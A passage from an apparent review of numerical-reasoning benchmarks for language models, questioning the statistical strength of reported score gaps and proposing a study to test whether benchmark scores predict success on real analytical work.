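Gwiazda and colleagues say the benchmark distinguishes well between GPT-5 and GPT-4o, but the gap on share prices is only 3 points. Each of those scores has a standard error of more than 3 points, and the true error is probably larger because each template supplies four or five questions. The 16-point gap on weather is more convincing, though it rests on only about twenty templates. There is no human score for comparison, and at least one finance template has a doubtful answer key.

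This test is far from an analyst's work. One question charts 2,000 days of closing prices and asks for the relative strength index at the end. The index compares recent gains with recent losses, usually over 14 days, and those days take up less than 1% of the chart's width. An analyst would calculate it with a standard formula. Gwiazda and colleagues suggest letting models write and run code for such questions, which would show whether the low scores come from the charts or from a poor understanding of finance.

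### Does a score predict success?

No study appears to have tested whether models that score higher on NumericBench, or on the other benchmarks described here, do better at real tasks. The existing evidence only compares results between tests. In *TimeART*'s results, the four models ranked in almost the same order with and without tools, which is mildly encouraging. But Ni found that scores on isolated number tasks don't reliably predict scores on tasks with numbers in context. If results carry over poorly between benchmarks, there is little reason to assume that they carry over to real work. Ni also mentions medical systems that fail to compare drug doses and financial summaries with miscopied figures. These cases show that numerical errors matter, but not that a benchmark would have identified the models that make them.

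A useful study would start with questions that analysts, engineers or forecasters had asked in their work, along with the files they were using. Several hundred questions would be enough if they came from many people. Each model would answer with the tools people normally use, and experts who didn't know which model had produced an answer would check it against their own work. The researchers would then compare success on these tasks with each model's benchmark scores, with and without tools.

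The number of models matters as much as the number of questions. If ten models showed a correlation of 0.6 between benchmark scores and real success, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.89, so the true correlation could be zero. With thirty models and the same correlation, it would run from 0.31 to 0.79. Different versions of the same model would add less information than unrelated models, because they tend to share strengths and weaknesses.

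A high correlation wouldn't be enough, because newer models are better at nearly everything, and a test of history or grammar might predict success just as well. The analysis would therefore have to include a score for general ability:

success = α + β × numerical score + γ × general score

If β is close to zero, the numerical benchmark adds almost nothing to what the general score predicts. The researchers should estimate β separately for tasks whose data come in a clean file and for tasks whose numbers are in scanned pages, charts or prose. Skill at reading numbers without tools should matter more for the second group, and if it doesn't, the main argument for testing that skill is wrong.
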